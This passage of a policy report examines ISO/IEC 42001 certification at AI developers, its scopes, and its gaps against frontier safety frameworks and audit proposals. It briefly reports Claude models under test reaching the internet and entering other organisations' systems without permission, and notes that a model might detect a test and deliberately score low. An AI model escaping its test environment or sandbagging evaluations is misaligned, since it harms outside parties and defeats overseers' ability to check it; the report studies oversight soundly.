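The certificates would fill many of these gaps, since a certificate normally lists its issuer, scope and expiry date. AWS and Microsoft provide theirs through their customer portals, Anthropic through its trust centre, and Google through the IAF's public database. Oracle tells customers to ask the auditor or their account team.

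Anthropic would have needed a surveillance audit by about January 2026 to keep its certificate. It hasn't announced one, but CEPA still counted it among the certified companies after July 2026, which suggests that it passed. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, runs a public register of companies. Its *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) shows an entry for the standard dated 21 October 2025, which is when the entry was created or renewed and not necessarily when an audit took place.

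Mistral, a French developer, tells customers that it complies with SOC 2 and two ISO standards for security and privacy, but does not mention ISO/IEC 42001. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Listings for xAI* (2026) show only a security questionnaire that xAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot, filled in itself.

It is unclear whether Meta or the main Chinese developers are certified. CEPA's list of certified companies leaves out Meta, but it also leaves out Cohere and Oracle, so absence from the list is weak evidence that a company is uncertified. Chinese companies hold a large share of the world's certificates for older standards, so they may hold some for ISO/IEC 42001 too, even though American companies' announcements are easier to find.

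### OpenAI's missing certificate

OpenAI's *Security & privacy* page shows a badge with the words "ISO 42001 Certified", but the text beside it says only that OpenAI "maintains" an AI management system under the standard, covering its consumer and business products and models. The same page says that OpenAI maintains *certifications* for the security and privacy standards, ISO/IEC 27001 and 27701. A company can run a management system without an outside audit, so the text alone doesn't establish that anyone has certified OpenAI's AI management system.

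OpenAI's other pages add to the doubt about its ISO/IEC 42001 certification. *Product compliance status*, dated 28 July 2026, has a table of eight enterprise products with columns for SOC 2, ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 27701, but none for ISO/IEC 42001. *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* also omits the standard from its list. The introduction to OpenAI's *Trust Portal* includes a notice about the ISO/IEC 27001 certificate and where to view it, but no similar notice for ISO/IEC 42001.

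The discrepancy is most likely due to timing. The security page refers to the product compliance table, whose first version is dated 28 July, so the page's current wording is probably no older than that. CEPA's article, which lists OpenAI as certified, also appeared after July. If OpenAI was certified in the second half of 2026, the July table would be correct for its date and the other pages would be out of date.

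OpenAI may also have left the standard out of the table because the table is organised by product, while the certificate covers the company's AI work as a whole. This is less convincing, because ISO/IEC 27001 is also a management-system standard and has its own column. The remaining possibility is that whoever designed the badge used the word "certified" loosely. CEPA's article doesn't rule this out, since it names no auditor and could have relied on the badge. A copy of the certificate would show whether OpenAI is certified and for what.

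### What the scopes include

The role a company claims is often the best public clue to whether its certificate covers model training. Schellman's *Understanding Your AI Role in ISO 42001 Certification* (2024) explains the main roles, which come from the vocabulary standard ISO/IEC 22989. An AI producer designs, develops and tests AI systems. An AI provider offers products or services that use AI systems, whether it built the AI or bought it. An AI customer uses a system that another organisation supplies. One company can have several roles, and Schellman expects most of its clients to be providers.

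Azure AI Foundry Models, a Microsoft cloud service, includes models made by OpenAI. Microsoft's auditor could check how Microsoft selects those models, hosts them and responds when they fail, but Microsoft's certificate is no evidence that anyone audited OpenAI's training runs. ISO/IEC 42001 has controls on suppliers, so Microsoft must consider whether OpenAI's practices fit Microsoft's approach to responsible AI. That may not show an auditor much about what OpenAI does. Oracle says that when its services use another company's model, it refers customers to whatever the developer has published about the model's design, training and testing. Those customers then rely on the developer's own account instead of an inspection.

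The same caution applies to AWS's certificate. Amazon Bedrock offers Amazon's own models as well as other companies', and the name of the service doesn't show whether the certificate covers the people who train Amazon's models.

Google's certificate covers the Gemini app, but its published scope does not mention Google DeepMind, the part of the company that develops the Gemini models. Schellman's guide gives Google DeepMind as an example of a producer and Google Cloud's AI platform as an example of a provider. Google told customers that certification shows Gemini "has been developed, deployed, and maintained responsibly". A management-system certificate cannot show that much, and the claim about development also depends on whether Google DeepMind's work was in scope.

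Suppose a developer has three teams. The first trains a model in spring, the second uses it over the summer to write the company's own software, and the third puts it into a chatbot that goes on sale in the autumn. If the certificate covers "the chatbot service", the auditor will look at the third team's risk assessments, test results and complaints. The first team is in effect a supplier to the third, so the auditor may see little of its work beyond the documents it handed over. The second team's work is outside the scope. The developer could still truthfully announce that its chatbot has ISO/IEC 42001 certification.

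**Model families.** IBM's certificate is more likely to cover training. IBM releases Granite under an open licence, so many users download the models and run them on their own computers. IBM provides no service in those cases, so an auditor can examine only how it builds and releases the models. Gauthier and Leist describe a system that tracks the origin and licences of more than 2.7 petabytes of training data, the kind of record the standard's data controls call for. They also say that IBM stress-tests the models against real-world threats and signs them digitally, but they describe these measures as "beyond certification requirements". The certificate covers only the Granite language models, so it is not evidence of how IBM manages its other AI.

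Anthropic and OpenAI describe their management systems in the broadest terms. Anthropic's announcement refers to "our AI management system" without limiting it to a product, and mentions policies for how the company designs, develops and deploys AI. That wording suggests that the system covers training, but only the scope on the certificate can confirm this. An Anthropic support article lists the standard among the credentials for its commercial products, such as Claude for Work, and refers users of the consumer versions to another page. The consumer versions may still be in scope, since both run on the same company's models.

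OpenAI states the widest scope. It includes consumer products, business products and models, and OpenAI describes itself as a producer as well as a provider. If a certificate with that wording exists, it must cover some of the work of training models. It might not cover research that hasn't yet produced a model for release, depending on how it defines "models".

None of these companies says publicly that its certificate covers the AI its own staff use, although the standard allows it to. Schellman advises a company that is both an AI customer and an AI provider to base its certificate's scope on the provider role, reasoning that its customers care most about the system they deal with directly. A developer that follows this advice may well leave out its internal tools.

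### Did companies that sell to businesses go first?

All the early holders sell to businesses, as the theory of buyer pressure predicts. AWS and Google Cloud rent computing to other companies, Anthropic sells model access to software developers and offices, and Cohere sells mainly to large organisations. xAI, which became known through a chatbot on a social network, has no public certificate. Techzine's *Is Grok enterprise ready?* reports that xAI emphasised SOC 2 and privacy law instead when it launched versions of Grok for companies.

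This is weaker support for the theory than it looks, because nearly every large AI developer sells to businesses. Mistral does, and OpenAI did long before it mentioned this standard. Both went through audits for older standards that business customers often ask about. Developers may rarely want the certificate unless they sell to businesses, but selling to businesses isn't enough to explain who got one first.

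How cheaply a company can get certified may explain more. In the post announcing the Gemini app's certification, Google also announced certification to ISO 9001 and three security and privacy standards, and compliance with HIPAA, the American health-privacy law. A company with a department that handles audits all year can add one more at little extra cost. IBM had already worked with Schellman on several compliance projects, which may be one reason it needed less than three months. Cohere is an exception, since it announced ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 27001 on the same day and so can't have been extending a long-established certificate.

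In signalling theory, a certificate is informative because it costs well-run firms less to earn. But a large company may find an audit cheap because it has many compliance staff, whether or not it manages AI well. Before certification, IBM's Granite had ranked in the top five of a Stanford index of how open developers are about their models, but one company's openness score is only weak evidence that certification signals quality.

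The early dates also reflect when auditors became available. AWS, Google and Anthropic all announced accredited certificates within four months of ANAB's first accreditation for the standard. Imitation is a less likely reason for the close timing. If certification took Google and Anthropic about as long as it took IBM, both had started before AWS announced its certificate. They may still have expected their rivals to certify, or had the same customers asking them for certification.

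Oracle may have been interested for a different reason, since it took an active part in developing the standard. Companies learn what a standard requires by helping to draft it, so they may be keener to certify, like the countries that helped draft ISO 14001.

Nearly every company claimed to be first in some category. AWS said it was the first "major cloud service provider" to announce a certificate, and IBM said it was the first "major open-source AI model developer" to do so. Google said that no other AI product for office work had matched Gemini's set of credentials, and Anthropic said it was one of the first certified frontier developers. These companies evidently think a certificate is worth more while their rivals lack one. By late 2026 AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft were all certified, so a buyer could no longer use the certificate to choose between them, although it could still ask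 which services each certificate covered.

### Customers or regulators

The announcements mostly address customers. Patil says that the audit gives AWS customers further assurance, and Microsoft says that its certificate helps customers meet their own compliance duties. In a post about the Gemini app for administrators of office software, Google promises "peace of mind" about the personal, financial and medical data that their staff enter. This fits the prediction that buyers care most about certificates that protect buyers. Google's post fits it especially well, because it could have emphasised effects on society, which ISO/IEC 42001 also covers.

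Schellman's guide comes closest to direct evidence of buyer pressure, saying that organisations generally build the scope of their ISO certificates around customer-facing services because customers are usually the ones who ask for certification. Schellman earns money from such requests and was describing its experience with ISO standards in general, not ISO/IEC 42001 alone. Still, the scopes of the AWS, Google and Microsoft certificates closely match its description. If customers had no influence, more certificates would probably follow companies' internal structure, with separate ones for research or training.

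The announcements don't show that any customer made certification a condition of buying. A sales team may expect customers to ask about certification, or may want it for marketing.

In the announcements, the companies present regulation mainly as a problem for their customers. Manfra mentions the EU AI Act, then says Google's certificate can support customers' own compliance efforts. Microsoft uses similar language and says that customers can "inherit" some of its controls. According to the page on Microsoft 365 Copilot, customers can use Microsoft's certificate in their own assessments, but they must hire an assessor to examine the customer's organisation and how it has set up the software.

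European law may soon give companies a reason to show regulators something other than an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. CEPA reports that CEN and CENELEC published their standard for providers of high-risk AI systems in July 2026, although the European Commission still had to recognise it. CEPA expects companies to adopt both standards and use ISO/IEC 42001 as the commercial credential. It warns that small suppliers may struggle to pay for consultants and auditors.

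Anthropic also presents its certificate to the wider public. Its page on voluntary commitments lists the certificate, alongside pre-release tests of new models and research on emerging risks, as evidence that outsiders have validated its approach to risk. Anthropic is using the certificate here to support a claim about safety in general, which is harder to justify than a claim about orderly management.

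xAI, which has no public certificate, uses the standard in a document written to satisfy a law. The framework that xAI (2025) published to comply with California's law on frontier AI lists ISO/IEC 42001 among its reference standards, together with an American government framework and industry guidance. xAI says that it evaluates these references in annual reviews and builds them into its tests and safeguards. A company can cite a standard in this way without letting an auditor check whether it follows it.

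## Whether certification covers the severe risks of frontier AI

ISO/IEC 42001 does not require a developer to test its models for dangerous capabilities, set capability thresholds or protect model weights. A developer can add all of these measures to its certified management system, and auditors can then check whether it follows its own rules. Some frontier developers may have added them, but no public audit document appears to show this.

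Leading developers mostly describe these practices in a separate document, called a frontier safety framework. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework. A typical framework names a few severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or major cyberattacks, and sets out the company's tests, thresholds and safeguards for each.

### The standard and the frameworks compared

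The clause numbers below come from the standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023). A developer may leave out any control listed in the table, but must give a reason.

| Practice | Nearest part of ISO/IEC 42001 | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability tests | Clause 6.1.4 (impact assessment), control A.6.2.4 (testing) | Requires documented tests and attention to foreseeable misuse, but no test for any particular danger |
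| Capability thresholds | Clause 6.1 (risk criteria) | Requires criteria of some kind, which need not be capability thresholds |
| Conditions for halting | Control A.6.2.5 (deployment) | Requires the developer to meet its own conditions for release, but sets none for pausing training |
| Protection of model weights | Clause 6.1.3 (risk treatment) | Permits it |
| Controls on internal use | Control group A.9 (use) | Requires rules for responsible use, if internal use is in scope |
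| Outside testing | None | Permits it |
| Incident reporting | Controls A.8.3 to A.8.5, clause 10.2 | Requires a plan for telling users, but creates no duty to tell a government or the public |

A developer can meet the testing requirements of ISO/IEC 42001 without testing for dangerous capabilities. The AI Verify Foundation (2024), a Singaporean body that compared the standard with its own testing framework, lists control A.6.2.4 as "AI system verification and validation". Engineers use those terms for checking that a system meets its specification and does what its users need, whereas dangerous-capability tests check for abilities that nobody asked for. For example, a chatbot could pass every test of accuracy and politeness and still be able to explain how to grow a dangerous virus.

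Clause 6.1.4 comes closer, because it requires the impact assessment to cover foreseeable misuse. If a model can answer hard virology questions, its developer could hardly call misuse for weapons unforeseeable, and an auditor could fairly ask where the assessment covers it. But the developer might include only one paragraph that calls the risk low. The standard has no rule on how hard testers must try to draw out a model's abilities. *CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) notes that it also has no classification of technical failures and no way to score risk.

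A frontier framework may require a pause if a test finds a dangerous capability or there is evidence that a model is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developer did not intend. ISO/IEC 42001 sets conditions only for release. Aviso Consultancy's restatement of the guidance on control A.6.2.5 lists passing tests, meeting performance targets and getting managers' approval as examples of release criteria. The standard also seems to have no separate control on withdrawing a model. When NIST, the American standards agency, matched its own AI risk framework to the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001, it paired its item on safely phasing out AI systems with general guidance on operation and monitoring.

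None of the 38 controls in ISO/IEC 42001 specifically addresses the theft of model weights. A developer that lists theft as a risk can add its own control or rely on ISO/IEC 27001, but companies largely choose their own level of protection under that standard too. Neither certificate shows whether the weights are safe from a foreign intelligence service or only from a careless employee.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) report in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that developers use new models internally before releasing them, and that some recent incidents involved models the public could not yet use. Safety rules that start at public release don't cover this period, when a company's most capable models are often already in use. ISO/IEC 42001's A.9 controls could cover internal use, but no certified developer says publicly that its certification scope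 includes it.

A certification audit is a form of outside scrutiny, but the auditors don't have to test any models. Specialist evaluators do test models, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that at the end of 2025 most of them had only an ordinary user's access, and that they paid comparatively little attention to how companies govern risk. A developer could therefore have both a certificate and outside test results without anyone having checked whether its managers acted on the results.

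Developers also differ widely in how much outside review they promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the commitments in their safety frameworks. For external audit and review, G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, scored 90 per cent, Anthropic 75, OpenAI 50 and Cohere 25, while Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI scored 10 each. Anthropic, Cohere and Google all hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, so in this small group a certificate is a poor guide to how much outside review a developer promises.

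Control A.8.4 requires a plan for communicating incidents to users of the AI system. According to IAPP's *ISO standard offers AI Management System template*, organisations must also document their obligations to report information about the system. But if a model under test broke into a stranger's computer, the stranger would not be a user, so the developer would have to warn them only if a law, a contract or its own procedures required it.

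Europe's adoption of the standard did not fill any of these gaps. CEN approved the ISO/IEC text on 13 March 2026 without modification.

### One capability, two thresholds

Suppose two developers, Aldgate and Birchfield, both worry that a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Both use the same test, 200 questions on handling dangerous viruses, and each promises to add filters and tighter security before releasing any model that scores above its own threshold. Aldgate sets its threshold at 40 per cent and Birchfield at 85 per cent. Each then trains a model that scores 60 per cent.

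| | Aldgate | Birchfield |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 40% | 85% |
| Model's score | 60% | 60% |
| What its own rules require | Filters and tighter security before release | Nothing more |
| What it does | Adds both, then releases the model | Releases the model |
| Auditor's finding | Conforms | Conforms |

Both companies have risk criteria, a documented test, a result and a manager's approval, and they hold the same certificate. The models they release to the public are equally capable, but only one has safeguards.

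A stricter developer can even do worse in the audit. If Aldgate's next model scores 45 per cent and the company releases it two weeks before the filters are ready, the auditor should record a nonconformity. Birchfield has a clean record, even though its unfiltered model is more capable. Aldgate could avoid a similar nonconformity in future by raising its threshold to 50 per cent, if its managers approve and properly record the change.

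As with the electricity supplier's risk threshold, an auditor could object if the 85 per cent limit contradicted Birchfield's own policy or broke a law, but no clause rules it out as too high. The requirement for comparable results covers only comparisons between Birchfield's own models from year to year, so Birchfield doesn't have to use the same limit as Aldgate.

Nobody knows what number the standard should set. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of 25 AI researchers who doubted that anyone could define effective red lines for the risk of AI automating AI research. A figure fixed in 2023 would probably have been useless by 2026. But a standard can constrain developers without fixing a number. It could require them to publish their thresholds, have an outside expert review the reasons for them, or explain publicly why they raised one, though ISO/IEC 42001 requires none of these.

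### Bringing a safety framework inside the certified system

A developer that wanted auditors to check its frontier safety practices could use the existing standard. According to the introduction to ISO/IEC 42001, an organisation can combine generally accepted frameworks, other international standards and its own experience to carry out processes such as risk management. The developer could include the teams that train and test models in the scope of its management system, adopt the thresholds in its frontier safety framework as risk criteria, and list the framework's safeguards as its own controls in its statement of applicability. Breaking a promise in the framework would then be a nonconformity.

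Suppose Aldgate's framework requires a virology test before every release. The auditor picks four releases from the past year and finds that one went out nine days before the test was run. The auditor doesn't need to know any virology to see that Aldgate broke its rule. Aldgate would have to find the cause and correct it. If it persistently failed to do so, the certification body would have to suspend the certificate.

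This arrangement could also give frontier safety practices some of the commercial backing they lack on their own, even if buyers never intended it. A bank that insists on the certificate to protect its own data has little reason to ask about biological weapons. But if the framework is part of the certified system, a developer that ignores it risks losing the certificate and, with it, the bank's business.

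Checks on procedure are worth having even if they don't assess outcomes. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* reports that in 2025 Anthropic's framework committed the company to a third-party review roughly once a year, limited to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". An ISO auditor could do much of the same work, supervised by an accreditation body and able to refuse a certificate. G42 has committed to a similar form of review, with yearly outside audits of compliance with its framework.

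It is unclear whether any developer has done this. Anthropic announced that its certification "builds on" earlier work, including the Responsible Scaling Policy and Constitutional AI, a method of training a model to follow a written set of principles. This may mean that the policy is part of the certified system, or only that Anthropic already had experience writing and following such rules. Anthropic doesn't say in the announcement that Schellman examined the policy, and there appears to be no public audit report or statement of applicability that would show this. The certificate alone probably wouldn't settle the matter, because a certificate describes the scope of certification and doesn't normally list what the auditor read.

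OpenAI describes its AI management system in one sentence on its security page, and that sentence doesn't mention the Preparedness Framework. Bodkin and colleagues write that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold accredited certificates that cover model development as well as products. If that is right, the audits at both companies probably cover the staff who run dangerous-capability tests. But auditors examine only a sample and may never ask for a test report.

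### What auditors would still miss

Even in this best case, the developer writes the rules that the auditor applies. The developer can leave the framework out of the system, include only the easy parts, or loosen a threshold before a release. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* makes a similar criticism of Anthropic's procedural reviews, which do not assess the risks themselves or how effective the safeguards are.

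*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that in ISO 31000, ISO's general guide to managing risk, "treating" a risk can mean transferring it to someone else or simply accepting it, as well as reducing it. The paper uses the narrower term "mitigation" to rule out transfer and acceptance. ISO/IEC 42001 also allows managers to accept remaining risks. This is sensible when the risk is a wrong electricity bill, because the company can compensate the customer. But a developer's managers have no obvious right to accept a risk of mass death on behalf of strangers, and the company could never compensate the victims.

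Auditors would also find it hard to judge the tests. A model may score low on a virology test because it lacks the knowledge, because the testers prompted it poorly, or because it detected the test and gave worse answers than it could. The records would show the same low score in each case. An auditor with experience of management systems can confirm that the test took place on schedule, but working out why the model scored low requires specialists with access to it.

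Yearly audits are also slow for this industry. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a model or the software around it can make an audit's conclusion misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, so that the finding lapses when those conditions change. ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't require anyone outside the company to review such changes until the next audit.

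ISO/IEC 42001 requires evidence that staff are competent, but Bodkin and colleagues argue that its audits check whether management processes exist, not whether the people responsible understand what they are building. They report that AI now writes 75 per cent or more of the new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and they quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who barely looks at raw code any more. A developer could show an auditor complete staff training records and signed approvals for a change to its model-training code, even if no human had read the change.

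Their remedy is a "comprehension audit". An independent auditor picks a piece of research or engineering work, and the people responsible for it have to explain its design, behaviour and results without help from AI. They don't have to explain exactly why a neural network behaves as it does, because nobody in the industry knows. If the team fails, work on the affected part stops until they can explain it. Repeated failures suspend the unit's authority to release models. Bodkin and colleagues say they know of no other published scheme for frontier AI that requires teams to understand their work in this way before continuing it.

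The certificate may also reassure people about risks it doesn't cover. Anthropic called its certification "independent validation" of a comprehensive framework for identifying, assessing and mitigating potential risks. People who have heard Anthropic warn about biological weapons may well think that somebody has checked its safeguards against them.

### Incidents at certified developers

In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta disclosed incidents in which models under test reached beyond their test environments. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without permission, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

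It is tempting to conclude that certification failed, at least at Anthropic, which was probably still certified. But a certificate is no promise that accidents won't happen. To use the incidents as evidence about certification, a researcher would need several facts that the companies have not set out together:

- **Dates.** When each incident began, when the developer discovered it, and whether the certificate was valid throughout. OpenAI has published no date for its certificate, so its incidents can't yet be placed before or after certification.
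- **Scope.** Whether the certificate covered the team that ran the test, the test environment and the model, which might not have been on sale. If it covered only a commercial service, the incident says little about the audit.
- **Rules.** Whether the developer had a written procedure for keeping models under test away from the internet, and whether staff followed it. A broken rule is something auditors might have caught. If there was no rule, the fault lies in the risk assessment or in how little the standard demands.
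- **Response.** Whether the certification body carried out a special audit or recorded a nonconformity afterwards.

The order of events matters especially for Anthropic's four cases, because clause 10.2 requires an organization to look for the same fault elsewhere. If the same fault caused another case after Anthropic found the first, its corrective action was too slow or too narrow. If all four happened before anyone noticed, and Anthropic discovered one and then searched for and found the rest, it did what the clause requires.

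Comparing certified and uncertified developers would also be difficult because outsiders see only the incidents that a developer finds and discloses. Suppose two developers each have ten incidents in a year. One searches its logs thoroughly and reports the eight it finds, while the other finds and reports two. A count of disclosures would make the more careful developer look four times as dangerous. If certification improves monitoring, certified developers could easily look worse than uncertified ones.

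### Rules and audits aimed at frontier risk

Several laws, proposals and pledges deal with severe risks more directly. None of them treats an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as enough.

The safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers models that pose "systemic risk", the AI Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. Developers that sign it commit to testing for such risks, deciding in advance which levels are acceptable, protecting their models against theft, using independent outside evaluators in many cases and reporting serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. They still choose much of the detail, but they have to send their framework and reasoning to the AI Office. Birchfield would therefore have to justify its 85 per cent to a regulator, which an ISO auditor could not require.

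California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they incorporate national and international standards and industry best practices. The law doesn't name ISO/IEC 42001 or require certification, although a developer can list the standard, as xAI does. The framework must also cover thresholds for catastrophic risk, the security of unreleased model weights, the use of outside assessors and risks from internal use. Aldgate and Birchfield could probably both comply with SB 53, but anyone could compare their thresholds, and a developer that violated its own framework would break the law.

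American lawmakers have given the standard a larger role elsewhere. According to Dhiman, Colorado's original AI Act, which the state repealed and replaced in 2026, recognised both ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's framework as a basis for a legal defence. The act covered AI used in consequential decisions such as hiring and lending, where the possible victims are individual applicants. This is weak evidence, from one repealed law, that legislators find the standard more useful for this kind of harm than for catastrophic risk.

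Brundage and colleagues propose frontier AI audits that differ from ISO certification in almost every respect that matters for severe risks. Auditors would examine the whole company, including its internal use of models, and see non-public material such as model internals, training processes and records of how managers reached decisions. They would choose some of the measures themselves instead of accepting the company's. They would also test the company's claims against regulations and industry best practice, so a threshold far out of line with other companies' could count against the company.

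The proposal includes four AI Assurance Levels, which rank audits by how much confidence they justify. Level 1 is the best of current practice. Brundage and colleagues count the research organisation METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first audits to reach it. Level 2, their near-term goal for the leading developers, requires auditors to have more access and rely less on the company's word. Bodkin and colleagues say auditors at this level would spend months with a developer and interview its staff. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet technically feasible.

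None of the proposal's eight recommended next steps relies on ISO/IEC 42001. Brundage and colleagues call instead for a new accreditation programme for frontier auditors and a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees accountants in the United States. They also want governments to require frontier audits when buying AI, and argue that insurers could offer better terms to companies that build on audited models. Both ideas would create buyer pressure for frontier safety where little exists now, because a customer whose supplier had no audit would lose a contract or pay a higher premium. But these are proposals, and Brundage and colleagues worry that frontier audits could turn into box-ticking.

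The closest thing to a working scheme in the United States is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes the accord's four layers of controls in detail and mentions no audit standard, but each layer has a close counterpart in ISO/IEC 42001.

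| Layer of the accord | Nearest part of ISO/IEC 42001 | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls on models during training and deployment | Clause 8 and Annex A | The accord names cyber, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack or enter systems in unintended ways |
| An internal team that checks the controls | Clause 9.2, internal audit | Little |
| An independent outside auditor or evaluator | The certification audit | The accord has no published rules for auditors |
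| An independent committee of the board | Clause 9.3, management review | Under ISO/IEC 42001 the company's own top managers do the review |

The accord covers the subjects that ISO/IEC 42001 leaves open, but it lacks key parts of the ISO certification system, including accreditation, rules on audit length and a procedure for suspending certificates. A scheme that combined the two would be stronger than either, but someone other than the developer would still need to decide how much risk is too much.

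In early December the companies agreed on dates. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story, quotes the White House as saying that the companies will hire an auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026. The published commitments don't specify the auditor's qualifications or what it must examine. They seem to allow a company that already pays a certification body to hire the same firm and extend its yearly visit, but that would fall far short of the audits that Brundage and colleagues have in mind.

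The pledges are voluntary, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Each company will choose its own auditor and presumably pay it, as the plants in Gujarat did before the experiment there. The companies' minimum internal standards for their controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so an auditor may start work a month before the company has settled the standards to be checked.
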